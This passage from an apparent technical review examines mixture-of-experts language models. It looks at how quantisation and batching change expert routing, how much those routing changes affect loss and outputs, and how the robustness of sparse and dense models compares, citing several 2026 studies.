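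One reason is that the scores are close together. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured the gap between the last selected expert and the next one in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The median gap was between 0.05 and 0.08, and 62 to 79 percent of gaps were below 0.1. When such a near-tie causes a swap, the expert that is replaced usually has one of the smallest gate weights, which limits the damage.

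Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, measured how much the swaps matter by separating them from the other effects of quantisation. In OLMoE, 4-bit weights changed an average of 0.53 of a token's eight experts and raised the loss by 0.0866. When they ran the original model with its full-precision weights but the quantised model's choice of experts, the loss rose by only 0.0023, or 2.7 percent of that increase. As a check, they replayed the original model's own routes, which reproduced its loss exactly.

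Two similar experiments attribute more of the damage to routing:

| Experiment | Models | Intervention | Share due to routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakthivel and colleagues, 4 bits | OLMoE | quantised model's experts in the original model | 2.7% of the added loss |
| Felicio, 4 bits | OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B | original router scores in the quantised model | 7 to 15% of changed top tokens |
| Felicio, 8 bits | OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B | same | 48 to 66% of changed top tokens |
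| Chen and colleagues, 3 bits | Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE | quantised model's experts and gate weights in the original model | about 40% of the added loss |

The high share at 8 bits is less worrying than it looks, because 8-bit weights cause much smaller errors and change fewer predictions in total. Felicio adds that exact ties in the router may explain part of that share.

*EAC-MoE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the first row. Combining the quantised model's routing with full-precision weights raised the perplexity of Mistral's Mixtral from 3.84 to 4.17. Weight errors alone raised it to 4.21, and both together raised it to 4.65. This may be partly because 3-bit weights have larger errors than 4-bit ones, and because the test transferred the gate weights as well as the choice of experts. Mixtral also uses only two experts per token, so swapping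 one changes half the route. The small number of experts can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeekMoE uses six routed experts and gave a similar result.

Correcting the routers after quantisation can help. At about 3 bits, Chen and colleagues adjusted each router to reproduce its original high scores, which raised Mixtral's average accuracy on eight tasks from 68.9 to 72.2 percent, close to the original 72.6. *GEMQ* (2026) reports clear improvements from retraining only Mixtral's routers on 128 passages of text, which takes less than a minute. However, a retrained router may compensate for damaged experts, so these improvements don't prove that the old routes caused the loss in performance.

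Preserving more of the original routes doesn't always preserve quality. When Sakthivel and colleagues left OLMoE's routers unquantised, route changes fell by 20 percent, but the added loss rose from 0.087 to 0.098. They conclude that experts near the cutoff can largely replace one another. This is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' findings, because a swap can be harmless on average and still matter for a few hard tokens. The result also means a count of changed routes is a poor measure of reliability by itself.

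### Does the answer depend on the batch?

Servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size can change the rounding errors, and with them the output, even if the model always picks its most likely token. Dense models have this problem too. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), running text in a batch of 32 instead of alone changed 62 of 32,640 token choices in a dense model with half a billion parameters. In all 62 cases, the two most likely tokens were nearly tied. A sparse model also has near-ties between experts in every router.

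The direct comparison between sparse and dense models is weak evidence that routing makes output less consistent. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes running one prompt in five different batches and repeating this five times. The dense Qwen3-8B always gave the same text, and the dense Qwen3-14B gave two versions. Of the sparse models, Qwen3-30B-A3B also gave two versions, and GPT-OSS-20B gave an average of 3.8. The models differ in size and design, and the experiment did not record which experts they used, so it can't show that changes in routing caused the extra versions.

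A model can write different text and still reach the same answer. The same work tested prefix caching, which reuses earlier calculations when prompts begin with the same text. On GSM8K problems, caching changed 34 to 47 percent of the texts written by three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, but average accuracy changed by less than 1 point. Between 1.1 and 2.0 percent of answers went from right to wrong, and at least about as many went from wrong to right, so the models did not become less accurate overall. A user who asks only one question could still notice the change. No comparable test measures how often the answers change, rather than just the text, when the batch alters a sparse model's routes.

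In some designs, other users' requests can directly affect a token's route, even without rounding errors. If the system caps how many tokens an expert accepts, other requests can fill that expert. In expert-choice routing, each expert picks its highest-scoring tokens from the batch, so a token's route depends on the other tokens in the batch. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) reports that models trained this way had a validation loss of 2.910 when experts chose from 2,000 tokens at a time and 2.843 when they chose from 512,000. Ordinary top-k routing without a cap avoids this direct effect of other requests.

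### Comparisons with dense models

Noise in the router's input can also change which experts it selects. *Variational Routing* (2026) describes adding small amounts of noise at each layer separately and comparing the selected experts. The selection was highly unstable in the first two layers, and the paper calls standard routing brittle. But Xin's results and the quantisation experiments show that a change in the selected experts doesn't prove that the model's answer is fragile.

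In theory, the effect depends on whether the noise sends an input to the wrong expert. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) analyses simple linear experts that each specialise in one group of inputs. If noise makes an input from one group look like it came from another, the router sends it to an expert that never learned to process it. A dense model may then do better, because it learned from all the groups. In large models, experts are less sharply divided and most swaps are between experts with similar scores, so the theory may describe an unusually bad case.

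In *When Does Sparse MoE Help in Vision?*, Sun, Harn and colleagues (2026) compared the accuracy of sparse and dense image classifiers over several seeds, using ordinary images rather than noisy ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the result varied with the share of the model's computation that took place in the experts. The sparse model was 2.2 points less accurate than the dense model when that share was 5.5 percent, and 4.8 points more accurate when it was 83.3 percent. The experts also grew larger as the share rose, so the experiment doesn't isolate the share's effect.

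On ImageNet, changing only $k$ reversed the result. Sparse models that used more than one expert beat the dense model, and those that used one did worse. The difference was about 3.25 points and had the same direction at all five seeds. Sun and colleagues rescale the selected gate weights to sum to 1, so with $k = 1$ the prediction loss gives the router no gradient, which may contribute to the difference. Using two experts could also help for other reasons, such as averaging out their errors.

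A fair comparison of robustness in large language models would train a sparse and a dense model on the same data with equal computation per token, reword the same questions for both, and count how many correct answers become wrong. Xin's experiment comes closest, but it used tiny models and varied the rounding during training instead of the wording of the questions.
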